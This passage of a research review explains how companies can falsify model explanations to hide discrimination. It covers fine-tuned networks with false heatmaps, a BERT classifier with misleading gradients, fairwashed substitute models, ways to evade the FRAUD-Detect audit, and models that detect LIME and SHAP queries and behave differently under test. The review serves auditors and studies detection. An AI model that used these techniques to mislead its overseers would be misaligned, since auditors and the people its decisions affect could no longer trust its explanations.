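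This objective is looser than the one Anders and colleagues used, which kept the new model's outputs close to the old ones. Here only correct answers count, so the manipulated network may get different images right than the original did. A 2-point fall in accuracy could mean that it gets 2% of the images newly wrong and none newly right, or 5% newly wrong and 3% newly right.

### Useless heatmaps and false ones

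Heo and colleagues used the penalty to make heatmaps uninformative or to make them point to the wrong object. To make heatmaps uninformative, they trained networks to highlight the border of every picture, to give low scores to the pixels that had originally ranked highest, or to move the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original position. To make heatmaps point to the wrong object, they made composite pictures containing both an African elephant and a fire truck, and trained networks to swap the two explanations, so that the evidence for "elephant" appeared on the fire truck.

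A plausible false heatmap helps a manipulator more than a useless one. A doctor will distrust a model whose diagnosis apparently rests on the edge of the scan, but may trust one whose heatmap highlights a plausible organ. The distinction matters less with tabular data, because hiding one input makes the others look more important. Heo and colleagues give the example of a network that predicted people's incomes and relied heavily on race and sex. After fine-tuning, the explanation showed neither. Heo and colleagues describe the accuracy as essentially unchanged but give no figures.

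"Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation" reports both accuracy and success rates for its ImageNet networks. A manipulation succeeded on an image if the new heatmap passed a fixed threshold. For the attack that swaps the elephant and fire truck heatmaps, the new elephant heatmap's rank correlation with the old fire truck heatmap had to be at least 0.5 higher than its correlation with the old elephant heatmap. The thresholds were chosen by looking at heatmaps from different stages of training, so the success rates are only a rough guide.

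Each cell in the table gives the loss of top-1 accuracy in percentage points, followed by the success rate in brackets. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, and the column headings give its value before manipulation. The last two rows give separate success rates for the elephant and the fire truck.

| Manipulation | Method targeted | VGG19 (72.4%) | ResNet50 (76.1%) | DenseNet121 (74.4%) |
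|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | LRP | 0.6 (87.5%) | 3.1 (83.2%) | 1.9 (26.6%) |
| Highlight the border | Grad-CAM | 0.9 (89.2%) | 1.9 (97.3%) | 0.7 (81.8%) |
| Suppress the top pixels | LRP | 0.8 (96.3%) | 2.4 (61.5%) | 2.1 (53.8%) |
| Suppress the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 0.3 (96.0%) | 1.4 (99.9%) | 1.3 (98.3%) |
| Move the centre | LRP | 2.0 (99.9%) | 2.7 (63.3%) | 1.6 (51.9%) |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 1.8 (81.0%) | 1.4 (67.3%) | 2.0 (72.7%) |
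| Swap the two objects | LRP | 1.1 (94.5%, 95.0%) | 1.4 (34.0%, 31.5%) | 2.5 (0%, 0%) |
| Swap the two objects | Grad-CAM | 1.2 (1.0%, 70.0%) | 0.2 (76.0%, 87.5%) | 2.7 (4.0%, 0%) |

Accuracy falls by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The largest loss, 3.1 points on ResNet50, means 1,550 more mistakes on the 50,000 test images. Manipulations that reduced accuracy more were not consistently more successful. The smallest loss, 0.2 points, came from the Grad-CAM swap on ResNet50, which worked on most images. The swap on DenseNet121 reduced accuracy by 2.5 to 2.7 points and almost never worked, even though Heo and colleagues had raised λ from 2 to 15. They suggest that their threshold partly explains the low success rate, because some of DenseNet121's heatmaps did spread over both objects.

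DenseNet121 is also the smallest of the three networks, with about 8 million weights, compared with 26 million for ResNet50 and 144 million for VGG19. A small network may have less spare capacity for a second task, but the three networks differ too much in design to conclude that size is the reason.

Overall accuracy can also hide a loss in one category. Before the LRP swap, VGG19 had the right answer among its top five for 47 of 50 ordinary pictures of fire trucks, and afterwards for 39. Eight more mistakes lower accuracy on 50,000 images by less than 0.02 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice in the overall figure. Heo and colleagues think the change is small given how few pictures there were. On ResNet50, the same manipulation raised the number from 44 to 47. A company that manipulates explanations for one group of customers, and its auditor, would still be wise to check accuracy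 for that group separately.

### A second method often gives the manipulator away

An auditor may use a different explanation method from the one the manipulator targeted. When Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce uninformative Grad-CAM heatmaps, other methods usually gave much better explanations. The researchers tested LRP and the plain gradient for three kinds of uninformative heatmap on three networks, 18 comparisons in total. The manipulation's success rate was below 10% in 13 of them and above 50% in only two. On ResNet50, for instance, the border manipulation succeeded on 97.3% of Grad-CAM heatmaps, 0.8% of LRP heatmaps and none of the gradient maps.

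Manipulating LRP had wider effects. It raised the success rate for one of the other two methods above 50% in eight of 18 comparisons, and on VGG19 the LRP swap also worked on 96.5% of Grad-CAM heatmaps. A manipulator who doesn't know which method the auditor will use would therefore do better to target LRP, although this reduced accuracy more than targeting Grad-CAM did in eight of the 12 pairs in the table. A low success rate doesn't prove that a heatmap is accurate, since a badly distorted one can still miss the threshold.

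Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet50, then fine-tuned it so that Grad-CAM highlighted the image's border. Its accuracy stayed about the same after fine-tuning, on both ordinary and attacked images. A separate pixel-removal test suggested that manipulated networks still relied on the same parts of the image as before, even though their explanations had changed.

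### SmoothGrad and the ten-point loss

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was the large exception. Heo and colleagues tried to make VGG19's SmoothGrad maps highlight the border. By the time the maps looked convincing, the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct category is among its five best guesses) had fallen around 10 points from 90.9%, so its failures roughly doubled, from 9% to 19% of images. None of the eight manipulations in the table lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy by more than 1.1 points.

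A manipulator can falsify the gradient at one input by changing the slope of the model's output at just that point. Falsifying the average gradient over a neighbourhood requires changing the slope throughout it, which also changes the outputs there. The toy lender's rewritten gender term had the same limit, since its slope was zero at 0 and at 1 but still averaged −4 in between.

The 10-point loss comes from one network and one target, and Heo and colleagues judged by eye when the maps were convincing. In later experiments, SmoothGrad was much easier to mislead. If misleading it always reduced accuracy by 10 points, an auditor could get a good deal of protection just by requiring SmoothGrad, because a loss that large would ruin most commercial models.

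### Text classifiers with a second model inside

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) tried to manipulate explanations of BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They first fine-tuned the model directly to give misleading explanations, as Heo and colleagues had done, and found that this noticeably reduced accuracy, though they give no figures. They then trained a small second model that favours no answer over any other but has steep, misleading gradients, and added its outputs to those of the original model.

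A small term added to a model can change its gradient a lot while barely changing its output. If the toy lender adds 0.01 × sin(1000 × debt) to its score, no applicant's score moves by more than 0.01, but the slope with respect to debt can change by up to 10. For an applicant without debt, the slope goes from −2 to 8, so debt appears to matter twice as much as gender, which has a weight of −4.

Wang and colleagues built one merged model whose gradient highlighted the first word of the text, and another whose gradient highlighted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). The brackets in the table show how often the plain gradient ranked one of these decoy words as the most important in the text. In the original models, this happened in less than 14% of texts.

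| Task | Original accuracy | Pointing to the first word | Pointing to stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | 92.7% | 92.8% (99.5%) | 92.2% (97.2%) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 90.7% | 90.5% (98.3%) | 90.4% (79.2%) |
| Is the person a surgeon or a physician? | 95.9% | 95.5% (97.4%) | 95.5% (87.9%) |
| Answering questions, exact match | 77.0% | 77.0% (49.0%) | 73.4% (40.8%) |

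Most losses were half a point or less. The merged models gave the same answer as the originals on 99% of the reviews and 98% of the sentence pairs, so few individual predictions changed. Question answering was the exception. The stop-word manipulation lowered accuracy by 3.6 points there, and the largest loss again coincided with the lowest success rate.

SmoothGrad offered little protection. It ranked the first word highest in 98.3% of the manipulated reviews, almost as often as the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients did so in only 2.8%, compared with 2.2% before the manipulation. This may be because the misleading slopes cancel along the path from the reference to the input, as they do in the lender's sine wave, where debt's attribution changes by at most 0.02. SmoothGrad samples only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which is probably too small for them to cancel.

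Integrated Gradients resisted manipulation less when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients. It then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of reviews, and accuracy was still 92.4%. The same step barely worked on the sentence pairs, where the figure was 5.6%.

The surgeon and physician task shows how this kind of manipulation could hide discrimination. Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage a strong gender bias. The plain gradient gave words such as "he" and "her" 15% more attribution than the average word in the original model, but 56% less in the merged model, which was 0.3 points less accurate. Integrated Gradients still gave these words 54% more than average, so an auditor who used it would have found the bias.

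Merging limits the loss of accuracy but makes the model larger. Wang and colleagues started from the smaller standard version of BERT, and their merged model is as large as the larger standard version, so it takes more computing power to run.

### Easy tasks and newer networks

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) repeated the fine-tuning attack on ResNet18, a small network, and found the same accuracy as with ordinary training. The manipulated networks' gradients highlighted the top-left corner of every image. Their SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became unintelligible, although the attack did not target them.

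This conflicts with the 10-point loss less than it seems to, because ruining a SmoothGrad map is easier than making it show a chosen pattern. The tasks were also easy: recognising digits on cluttered backgrounds, pneumonia in X-rays and hair colour in portraits. The unmanipulated networks scored above 96% on all three. They scored 100% on the X-rays because Bhalla and colleagues had planted a faint patch of noise in every healthy image. Finding such a patch leaves a network plenty of capacity to produce a false gradient, whereas classifying ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where accuracy is around 75%, leaves much less.

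Results from 2025 fit this pattern. Piland and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures of irises into seven classes, including real eyes, printouts and patterned contact lenses. Networks trained to highlight the image border reached 97.7% accuracy, while those trained to highlight areas marked by human experts reached 97.2%. The false target therefore reduced accuracy no more than the experts' target did, but neither group had ordinary training, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost with either target. Piland and colleagues also manipulated four ImageNet networks, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional design, but published no accuracy figures for the manipulated networks. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) applied the same kind of manipulation to several two-class image tasks and describes performance as unaffected, though the manipulation only slightly distorted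 the heatmap of a network for detecting fake irises.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much accuracy a vision transformer or a large language model loses when someone fine-tunes it to falsify its attributions. Babadi and Karimipour, who altered images but not CLIP itself, call the security of explanations in such models largely unexplored. The closest measurements concern other kinds of explanation.

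Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied vision transformers that justify a decision by pointing to similar parts of stored example images, called prototypes. They replaced the prototypes in a bird species classifier with parts of cars, so that the model might match a bird's eye to a headlight. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% on one network, from 86.1% to 83.6% on another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% on the smallest. The average loss was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a cruder way of inserting the car parts. Such losses therefore depend on the manipulator's technique, and a better one may reduce them further.

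Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, falsified the feature visualisations of a much larger vision transformer, ViT-L/32. Feature visualisations are artificial images that show what a part of the network responds to most strongly. As they gave the manipulation more weight, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.97% to 76.58%, 75.96%, 72.42% and finally 0.10%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. They also found that the manipulation worked better on networks with more parameters. If the same is true of attributions, manipulating a network today would reduce its accuracy less than it did for the networks of 2019, but nobody has tested this.

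### When an auditor can see the loss

The company knows how accurate its model was before the manipulation, but the auditor usually doesn't. Heo and colleagues describe a regulator who receives only the manipulated model and cannot compare its explanations with the original ones. They conclude that the regulator cannot detect the bias. That goes too far for a lender's model, since an auditor can change the gender on an application and see whether the score moves. But without the original model, an auditor who measures 74.2% accuracy on a ResNet50 cannot tell from this number that the model used to score 76.1%.

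The auditor might instead check whether the model is less accurate than similar models. Even honest training runs produce different models, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Developers fix these choices with a number called a seed. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet with 50 different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 75.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and the best and worst runs were 0.44 points apart. A vision transformer varied about as much.

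Picard warned that these figures might be too low, because all the runs started from the same partly trained network. But in *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet50 with 100 seeds and also found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Random variation is therefore much too small to explain a loss of 1 or 2 points on ImageNet. Of the 24 losses that Heo and colleagues measured, 22 are larger than the gap between Picard's best and worst ResNet50 runs.

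The random seed affects accuracy more on small datasets. Picard trained a small network on CIFAR10 with 10,000 seeds, and accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Anders and colleagues found a loss of 0.39 to 0.94 points on CIFAR10, which is smaller than that 1.82-point spread. However, two runs that differ only in their seed would rarely differ by as much as the larger losses, since the standard deviation was only 0.23 points.

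A manipulator could recover some of the lost accuracy by trying many random seeds and keeping the best model. In Picard's longer CIFAR10 runs, the best of 500 seeds beat the average by 0.7 points, and all 500 runs took only about eight hours on one GPU. On ImageNet, the best of 50 ResNet50 runs gained only 0.2 points. These gains may disappear if the auditor uses new test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on another.

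Differences in training method can hide a loss of accuracy much better. Wightman and colleagues compared eight published and new ways of training the same ResNet50, and its accuracy ranged from 75.3% to 80.4%. The standard version in the PyTorch library scores 76.1%, the same as the ResNet50 that Heo and colleagues started from. If a company trained its network with the best of these methods and then lost 3.1 points through manipulation, the network would still score 77.3%, and an auditor who compared it with the standard version would find it 1.2 points more accurate.

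The bird classifier with car prototypes reached 85.7% accuracy, 1.5 percentage points below the 87.2% that Baniecki and Biecek measured for their own unmanipulated version. Only they knew that result. Anyone else comparing the classifier with the published figure for the unmanipulated design, 85.8%, would have seen a loss of only 0.1 points.

An auditor who obtained the training data and the exact training method could train a copy without the manipulation and compare the two models' accuracy. Each run of the method that Wightman and colleagues used for their 100 seeds takes 55 hours on four GPUs. A loss of 1 point would be easy to see, since it is about ten times the standard deviation between seeds.

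For the toy lender, the size of the test set is a bigger obstacle. If its model is right about 80% of applicants, a test on 1,000 of them has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 78% or 82% by chance. Even an auditor who knew the original accuracy exactly would need about 6,400 applicants before a 1-point loss equaled two standard errors. The auditor would also need to know whether each applicant repaid, and the lender has no repayment records for applicants it turned down.

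## How far a fair-looking substitute model must disagree with the original

A lender that doesn't want to lose accuracy by retraining its model can give the regulator a fair-looking substitute instead. The substitute can't match the original perfectly, because it must give some people different answers in order to treat men and women more equally, but the number of different answers is small.

### Searching for a fairer rule list

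Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named the practice in *Fairwashing*. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a company's decisions and demand an explanation. The company looks for a readable substitute model that agrees with its own on as many of the complainants as possible while keeping unfairness low, measured by the demographic parity gap (the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions).

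Their substitutes were rule lists, short series of if-then rules that a reader tries in order until one applies. The search scored each list on its disagreements with the original, its parity gap and its length. It kept 50 lists for each of 12 settings, so the company could choose from up to 600. The company needs its model's answers for the complainants but not the model's weights.

On Adult Income, a set of US census records from 1994, the original model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and its predictions had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best substitute, a rule list, had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the original on 90.8% of people. On records of Florida defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending, the racial gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the substitute agreed with the original on only 74.8% of people. An auditor might well refuse an explanation that disagrees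 with the model about one person in four. Aïvodji and colleagues also used a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model, and it ranked gender second in the original income model and last in the substitute.

Explaining a single decision is easier still, because the substitute has to match only one answer. For every rejected woman tested in the income data, the search found a rule list that also rejected her and had a parity gap of zero among the people most similar to her. A gap of zero is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a rule that rejects everyone in that group also has one.

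### The smallest possible disagreement

The toy lender's substitute changed ten of 100 answers, all of them about women, which raised the women's approval rate by 20 percentage points. No substitute could have narrowed the gap by 20 points with fewer changes.

To see why, let the smaller group make up a share *p* of all applicants, and let *d*ₛ and *d*ₗ be the shares of the smaller and larger groups for whom the two models disagree. If the models disagree about 5% of a group, its approval rate can change by at most 5 points. Narrowing the gap by *x* therefore requires *d*ₛ + *d*ₗ to be at least *x*. The larger group's share, 1 − *p*, is at least *p*, so the overall disagreement *D* satisfies

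$$D = p\,d_s + (1-p)\,d_l \;\ge\; p\,(d_s+d_l) \;\ge\; p\,x$$

The cheapest method is to change answers only in the smaller group, and always in the same direction.

Suppose 1,000 women and 2,000 men apply for loans, and the original model approves 33% of the women and 50% of the men. To halve this gap of 17 percentage points, the substitute has to approve 85 women whom the original rejected. That is 2.8% of all applicants, for a fidelity of 97.2%. Halving the gap by rejecting more men instead would take 170 changes. To hide the entire gap, the substitute would have to approve 170 more women than the original, or 5.7% of applicants. If women were only a tenth of the applicants, halving the gap would take changes to less than 0.9% of all decisions.

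The disagreement looks much larger when measured within the smaller group. In the example, fidelity is 91.5% for women and 100% for men. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a related limit on the accuracy of fair models. If the original model's answers are treated as the correct ones, their result implies that a substitute with no gap must disagree with the original in at least one group at a rate of at least half the original gap, which is 8.5% here.

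*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model that gives the same answers on the audited sample. Each changed decision widens the gap by one divided by the size of the person's group. If *N* changes could widen the gap and the auditor checks *B* people, the company can still widen it by at least (*N* − *B*) divided by the size of the larger group. Flipping fewer answers can also help a company that falsifies its responses to audit queries avoid detection. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), the detector caught targeted changes, which needed the fewest flipped answers, 37% of the time and random changes 80% of the time.

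### Four datasets and several kinds of model

The bound assumes that a manipulator can change any answer. A real substitute has to be simple enough to read, so it can't pick out exactly the right 85 women. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra disagreement this causes. They trained neural networks and three kinds of decision-tree ensemble on four datasets, then fitted logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees as substitutes under 300 limits on unfairness. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data and with four measures of unfairness.

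The table gives their results for logistic regressions at most half as unfair as the original. The last column applies the bound above to the largest gap in each row. It assumes two groups of equal size, the case in which the substitute must disagree most with the original.

| Data and groups | Original parity gap | Fidelity of the substitutes | Disagreement needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
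| Adult Income (women, men) | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% | 4.3% |
| Marketing (aged 30–60, others) | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS (African-American, Caucasian) | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% | 7.0% |
| Default Credit (women, men) | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% | 0.8% |

The Marketing dataset records which customers of a Portuguese bank took out a term deposit, COMPAS is a version of the Florida data, and Default Credit covers late payments by Taiwanese credit card users. The fidelity figures apply to all four measures of unfairness, but the gaps are for demographic parity only.

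Default Credit is the closest of the four to the toy lender's business, but it is weak evidence about fairwashing because the original models favoured one sex by only 2 or 3 points, which left little unfairness to hide. Halving that gap accounts for less than one point of disagreement. The rest of the lost fidelity comes from the limits on how well a logistic regression can imitate the original.

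The same is true to a lesser extent of the other datasets. An unmanipulated logistic regression also disagrees with the original on many cases, and Aïvodji and colleagues found that limiting its unfairness reduced fidelity only slightly further. The bound applies to total disagreement, so a manipulator can redistribute the mistakes a simple model would make anyway, so that more of them favour women, without having to add 4% to an unmanipulated substitute's 8%.

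### New applicants and updated models

A substitute tailored to one group of complainants usually works about as well on another. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues saw slightly lower fidelity on people whom the company had not used to build the substitute. In their larger study, they found much the same combinations of fidelity and unfairness for such people as for the original group. Only a fraction of the substitutes lost enough fidelity to be detectable.

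This is to be expected of a simple model. The logistic regression for Adult Income uses 40 yes-or-no inputs and is trained on data from about 8,000 people, so it has little capacity to memorise individuals. Fitting a fairwashed substitute is mathematically the same problem as training a fair classifier, with the original model's predictions as the labels. Methods that make classifiers fair to people outside the training data would therefore help a fairwasher.

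A substitute built to explain one model can also agree closely with others. On the Adult Income dataset, a logistic regression built to explain a neural network agreed with that network on 95% of people, and with each of three other models trained for the same task on 93% to 95% of people. A company that updates its model may therefore be able to keep its old, false explanation. But transfer did not always succeed, and some combinations of model and fairness limit produced no usable substitute.

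Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that neither fidelity nor a change in fidelity is a reliable sign of fairwashing. They suggested that an auditor should measure the range of unfairness among all substitutes with about the same fidelity. This range was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, so a company had more room to choose a flattering substitute for Adult Income. But a wide range shows only that fairwashing was possible, because an honest company with the same data would have the same range.

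### Counting the errors in each group

Measuring fidelity within each group can reveal some manipulation that overall fidelity misses. The toy lender's substitute would fail this check, but a more careful manipulator could build one that passes.

This example uses the same 3,000 applicants and assumes that any readable substitute gets 10% of the original's answers wrong. The table compares an honest substitute with a fairwashed one. It has only one column for the men because both substitutes treat them identically.

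| | Men | Women, honest substitute | Women, fairwashed substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the original | 1,000 | 330 | 330 |
| Approved by both | 900 | 297 | 323 |
| Rejected by the original | 1,000 | 670 | 670 |
| Rejected by the original, approved by the substitute | 100 | 67 | 93 |
| Substitute's approval rate | 50.0% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The original model has a gap of 17 points between men and women. The gap is 13.6 points for the honest substitute and 8.4 for the fairwashed one, yet both substitutes have 90% fidelity to the original for each sex. The fairwashed substitute makes no more mistakes about women than the honest one does, but more of its mistakes favour them.

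Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved the general relationship between a substitute's errors and the parity gap. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the error for each person is the substitute's answer minus the original's. The change in the parity gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. In the table, the average error is zero for the men, and for the women it is 0.034 with the honest substitute and 0.086 with the fairwashed one. The signs of the errors therefore matter, but a plain fidelity score doesn't take them into account.

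Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), built a test called FRAUD-Detect on this unevenness. The auditor calculates two rates for each group. One is the share of people approved by the original whom the substitute also approves, and the other is the share of people rejected by the original whom the substitute approves. Each rate has a complement, which makes four numbers per group. If *r*₀ stands for a number in one group and *r*₁ for the matching number in the other, the statistic is

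$$C_{KL}=\sum r_0\,\ln\frac{r_0}{r_1}$$

This statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when the rates are the same in both groups, as they are for the honest substitute in the table (90% and 10% for both sexes). For the fairwashed substitute, the rates for women are 97.9% and 13.9%, and the statistic is 0.057. The order of the groups matters, and putting the men first gives 0.086. The auditor flags the substitute if the statistic exceeds a chosen threshold.

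The auditor needs query access only to the substitute. For the original, the complainants' applications and the decisions they received are enough, so a company can't defeat the test by refusing access to that model.

### Why honest substitutes look too fair

The honest substitute in the table also understates the gap, by 3.4 points, although its error rates are the same for men and women. Shamsabadi and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. When both groups have the same two rates, the substitute's gap is

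gap of the substitute = gap of the original × (share of approvals it keeps − share of rejections it turns into approvals)

In the example, this is 0.17 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.136. An imperfect substitute with equal error rates therefore always makes an unfair original look a little fairer, even if nobody intends it. With equal rates, the gap can disappear completely only if the substitute approves people equally often whatever the original decided, and such a substitute explains nothing about the original's decisions.

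By the same formula, a manipulator can pass the test by lowering the substitute's fidelity. A substitute that disagrees with the original on a quarter of all answers, evenly across both sexes, has a gap of 0.17 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.085. It hides half the discrimination, and its FRAUD-Detect score is zero. The rule list for the Florida defendants in the 2019 study came close to this, with a fidelity of 74.8% and a gap that fell from 0.17 to 0.080. Nobody reported its error rates by race, so its errors may have been uneven, but even errors could also have produced a gap of about that size. An auditor who uses FRAUD-Detect therefore also needs to require a minimum fidelity.

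### How well FRAUD-Detect works

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested their method on the COMPAS, Adult Income and Marketing datasets. They used the same four kinds of original model as the 2021 study, with logistic regressions and decision trees as substitutes. The divergence generally rose as the substitutes became fairer. They report that the divergence of an honest substitute and that of a fairwashed one could differ by more than 0.6. For decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the substitute's gap made the divergence four times as large.

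Their averages are less encouraging. The table shows the range of average divergences over the eight pairings of original and substitute models, for light (5%) and heavy (50%) fairwashing.

| Data | Light fairwashing | Heavy fairwashing |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.101–0.170 | 0.164–0.261 |
| Adult Income | 0.128–0.154 | 0.148–0.213 |
| Marketing | 0.033–0.053 | 0.034–0.059 |

On Marketing, the test barely distinguishes light from heavy fairwashing. The average never rose by more than 0.007 between the two, while results for the same pairing typically varied by 0.013 or more between random splits. The table also shows that no single threshold would work for all models. Lightly fairwashed substitutes on Adult Income scored at least twice as high as heavily fairwashed ones on Marketing, so an auditor would have to find out what is normal for each kind of data before judging a company.

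Shamsabadi and colleagues then considered a manipulator who knows about the test and looks for the fairest substitute that keeps fidelity high and divergence below the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a fairness gap of 0.214, the manipulator could hide the gap completely and still pass at a threshold of 0.2, but could only reduce it to 0.107 at a threshold of 0.1. They conclude that a company can't evade detection unless its substitute still shows a gap of more than 10 points, but this depends on a strict threshold.

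A strict threshold can also flag substitutes that conceal almost nothing. For the same kind of original and substitute, lightly fairwashed substitutes averaged 0.101, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag about half of them. The informed manipulator could still hide half the gap under that threshold. On Adult Income, the search for an evasive substitute did not find the best possible one, so a more capable manipulator might do better there than the published results suggest.

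Other factors can also make an honest substitute match the original more closely for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues, who had no intention to deceive, tested four explanation methods on data from finance, medicine, law school and criminal justice, and found that fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups. A simple model may fit one group's circumstances better than another's. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* also notes that some difference is inevitable when a substitute is imperfect.

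Small samples make the divergence less reliable. With 50 approved and 50 rejected people in each group, and true error rates of 10% throughout, chance alone would typically produce a divergence of about 0.03. If one group has no errors of some kind, the formula divides by zero and the result can be infinite. The toy lender's substitute would get an infinite score because it never approves a man whom the original rejected. That score would reflect a real difference between the groups, but an honest substitute tested on only a dozen cases could get one too.

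Most people who complain to a regulator had their applications rejected, so their complaints give the auditor only one of the two rates. FRAUD-Detect also needs one substitute model that covers many people, so it can't test an explanation made for a single applicant, which is the easiest kind to fairwash.

### Hiding gender and keeping the gap

Everything so far assumes the company wants to make the parity gap look smaller. But a lender may care more about hiding that its model uses gender at all, particularly now that Regulation B no longer includes the effects test. The minimum-disagreement bound gives no protection in that case, because if the substitute reproduces the whole gap, *x* is zero and the bound requires no disagreement.

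A substitute model can reject nearly the same women as the original without using gender, if some combination of other fields, such as occupation, working hours and employment history, predicts gender well. The toy lender has only income and debt, which can't identify which applicants are women, but a real application has many more fields. Aïvodji and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on substitutes that agree closely with the original but rely on different, innocuous-looking features. FRAUD-Detect would detect little in such a case, since the substitute's errors need not favour either group.

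The company may not even have to leave gender out. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, studied substitute decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. They showed that an operator can push the question about group membership as far down the tree as it likes, even when the original model never gives anyone in the group a favourable decision. They had expected heavy discrimination in the original to put this question near the top. A regulator who reads only the first few levels would miss the question.

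*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. It also finds that models can agree in their predictions without agreeing in their attributions, and it recommends checking a stand-in at the level at which it will be used. For the lender, that would mean comparing how the original and the substitute respond to gender, as well as how often they approve the same people.

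A regulator could demand more than high fidelity by requiring the substitute to give the same answer as the original on every input in a chosen domain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that impose this requirement. A substitute that meets it for all applicants has exactly the original's parity gap. The difficulty of finding one depends strongly on the types of model involved, and an exact substitute for a complicated model may be too long to read.

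Whether the substitute can hide the role of gender also depends on the choice of domain. If the domain covers only applications that people actually submit, the substitute can use other fields in place of gender wherever they predict it perfectly. This no longer works if the domain also includes each woman's application with only the gender changed, because the other fields are then identical in both versions, and the substitute must reverse its answer whenever the original does to match it.

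## Models that act differently on an explainer's test inputs

A regulator may refuse a substitute model and insist on querying the lender's own model with LIME or SHAP. The lender can deceive the regulator with a filter that sends real applications to a biased model and the explainer's altered copies to a harmless one. The drawbacks for the lender depend mostly on how often the filter misclassifies an input.

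### Why LIME and SHAP use impossible inputs

Both methods alter an application without checking whether the new values fit together. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so an applicant with two earlier loans may become one with 2.7. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's values with typical values from other people. If it changes a 60-year-old woman's age to 22 but keeps her 35 years of banking history, she opened her account 13 years before she was born. Such inputs do not occur in real data. They lie off the data manifold, where, as with gradients, a model can behave in any way without affecting a real decision.

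Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, reduced the COMPAS records of Florida defendants and LIME's altered copies of them to two dimensions and plotted both. Even with that loss of detail, the copies were distributed very differently from the real records, so telling them apart is not hard.

### Hiding a rule that uses only race or gender

Slack and colleagues started from rules that were as discriminatory as possible. For COMPAS (6,172 defendants), the rule predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. For Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities), it predicted violent crime from the white share of the population alone. For German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), it used only gender. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race, except for German Credit, where it used loan payments as a share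 of income.

With one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and for 91% in German Credit. In SHAP's rankings, the sensitive feature dropped out of first place in 84% of cases for COMPAS, 100% for Communities and Crime and 85% for German Credit. With two harmless features, these figures fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features.

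An auditor who reads only the top feature misses a large difference between the two methods. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) and recorded the three top-ranked features. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first and how often it ranked in the top three.

| Data and number of harmless features | LIME: first | LIME: top three | SHAP: first | SHAP: top three |
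|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 0% | 42% | 2% | 77% |
| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 17% | 35% | 71% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 0.5% | 4% | 54% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 1.5% | 1% | 38% |
| German Credit, one | 0% | 2% | 0% | 45% |

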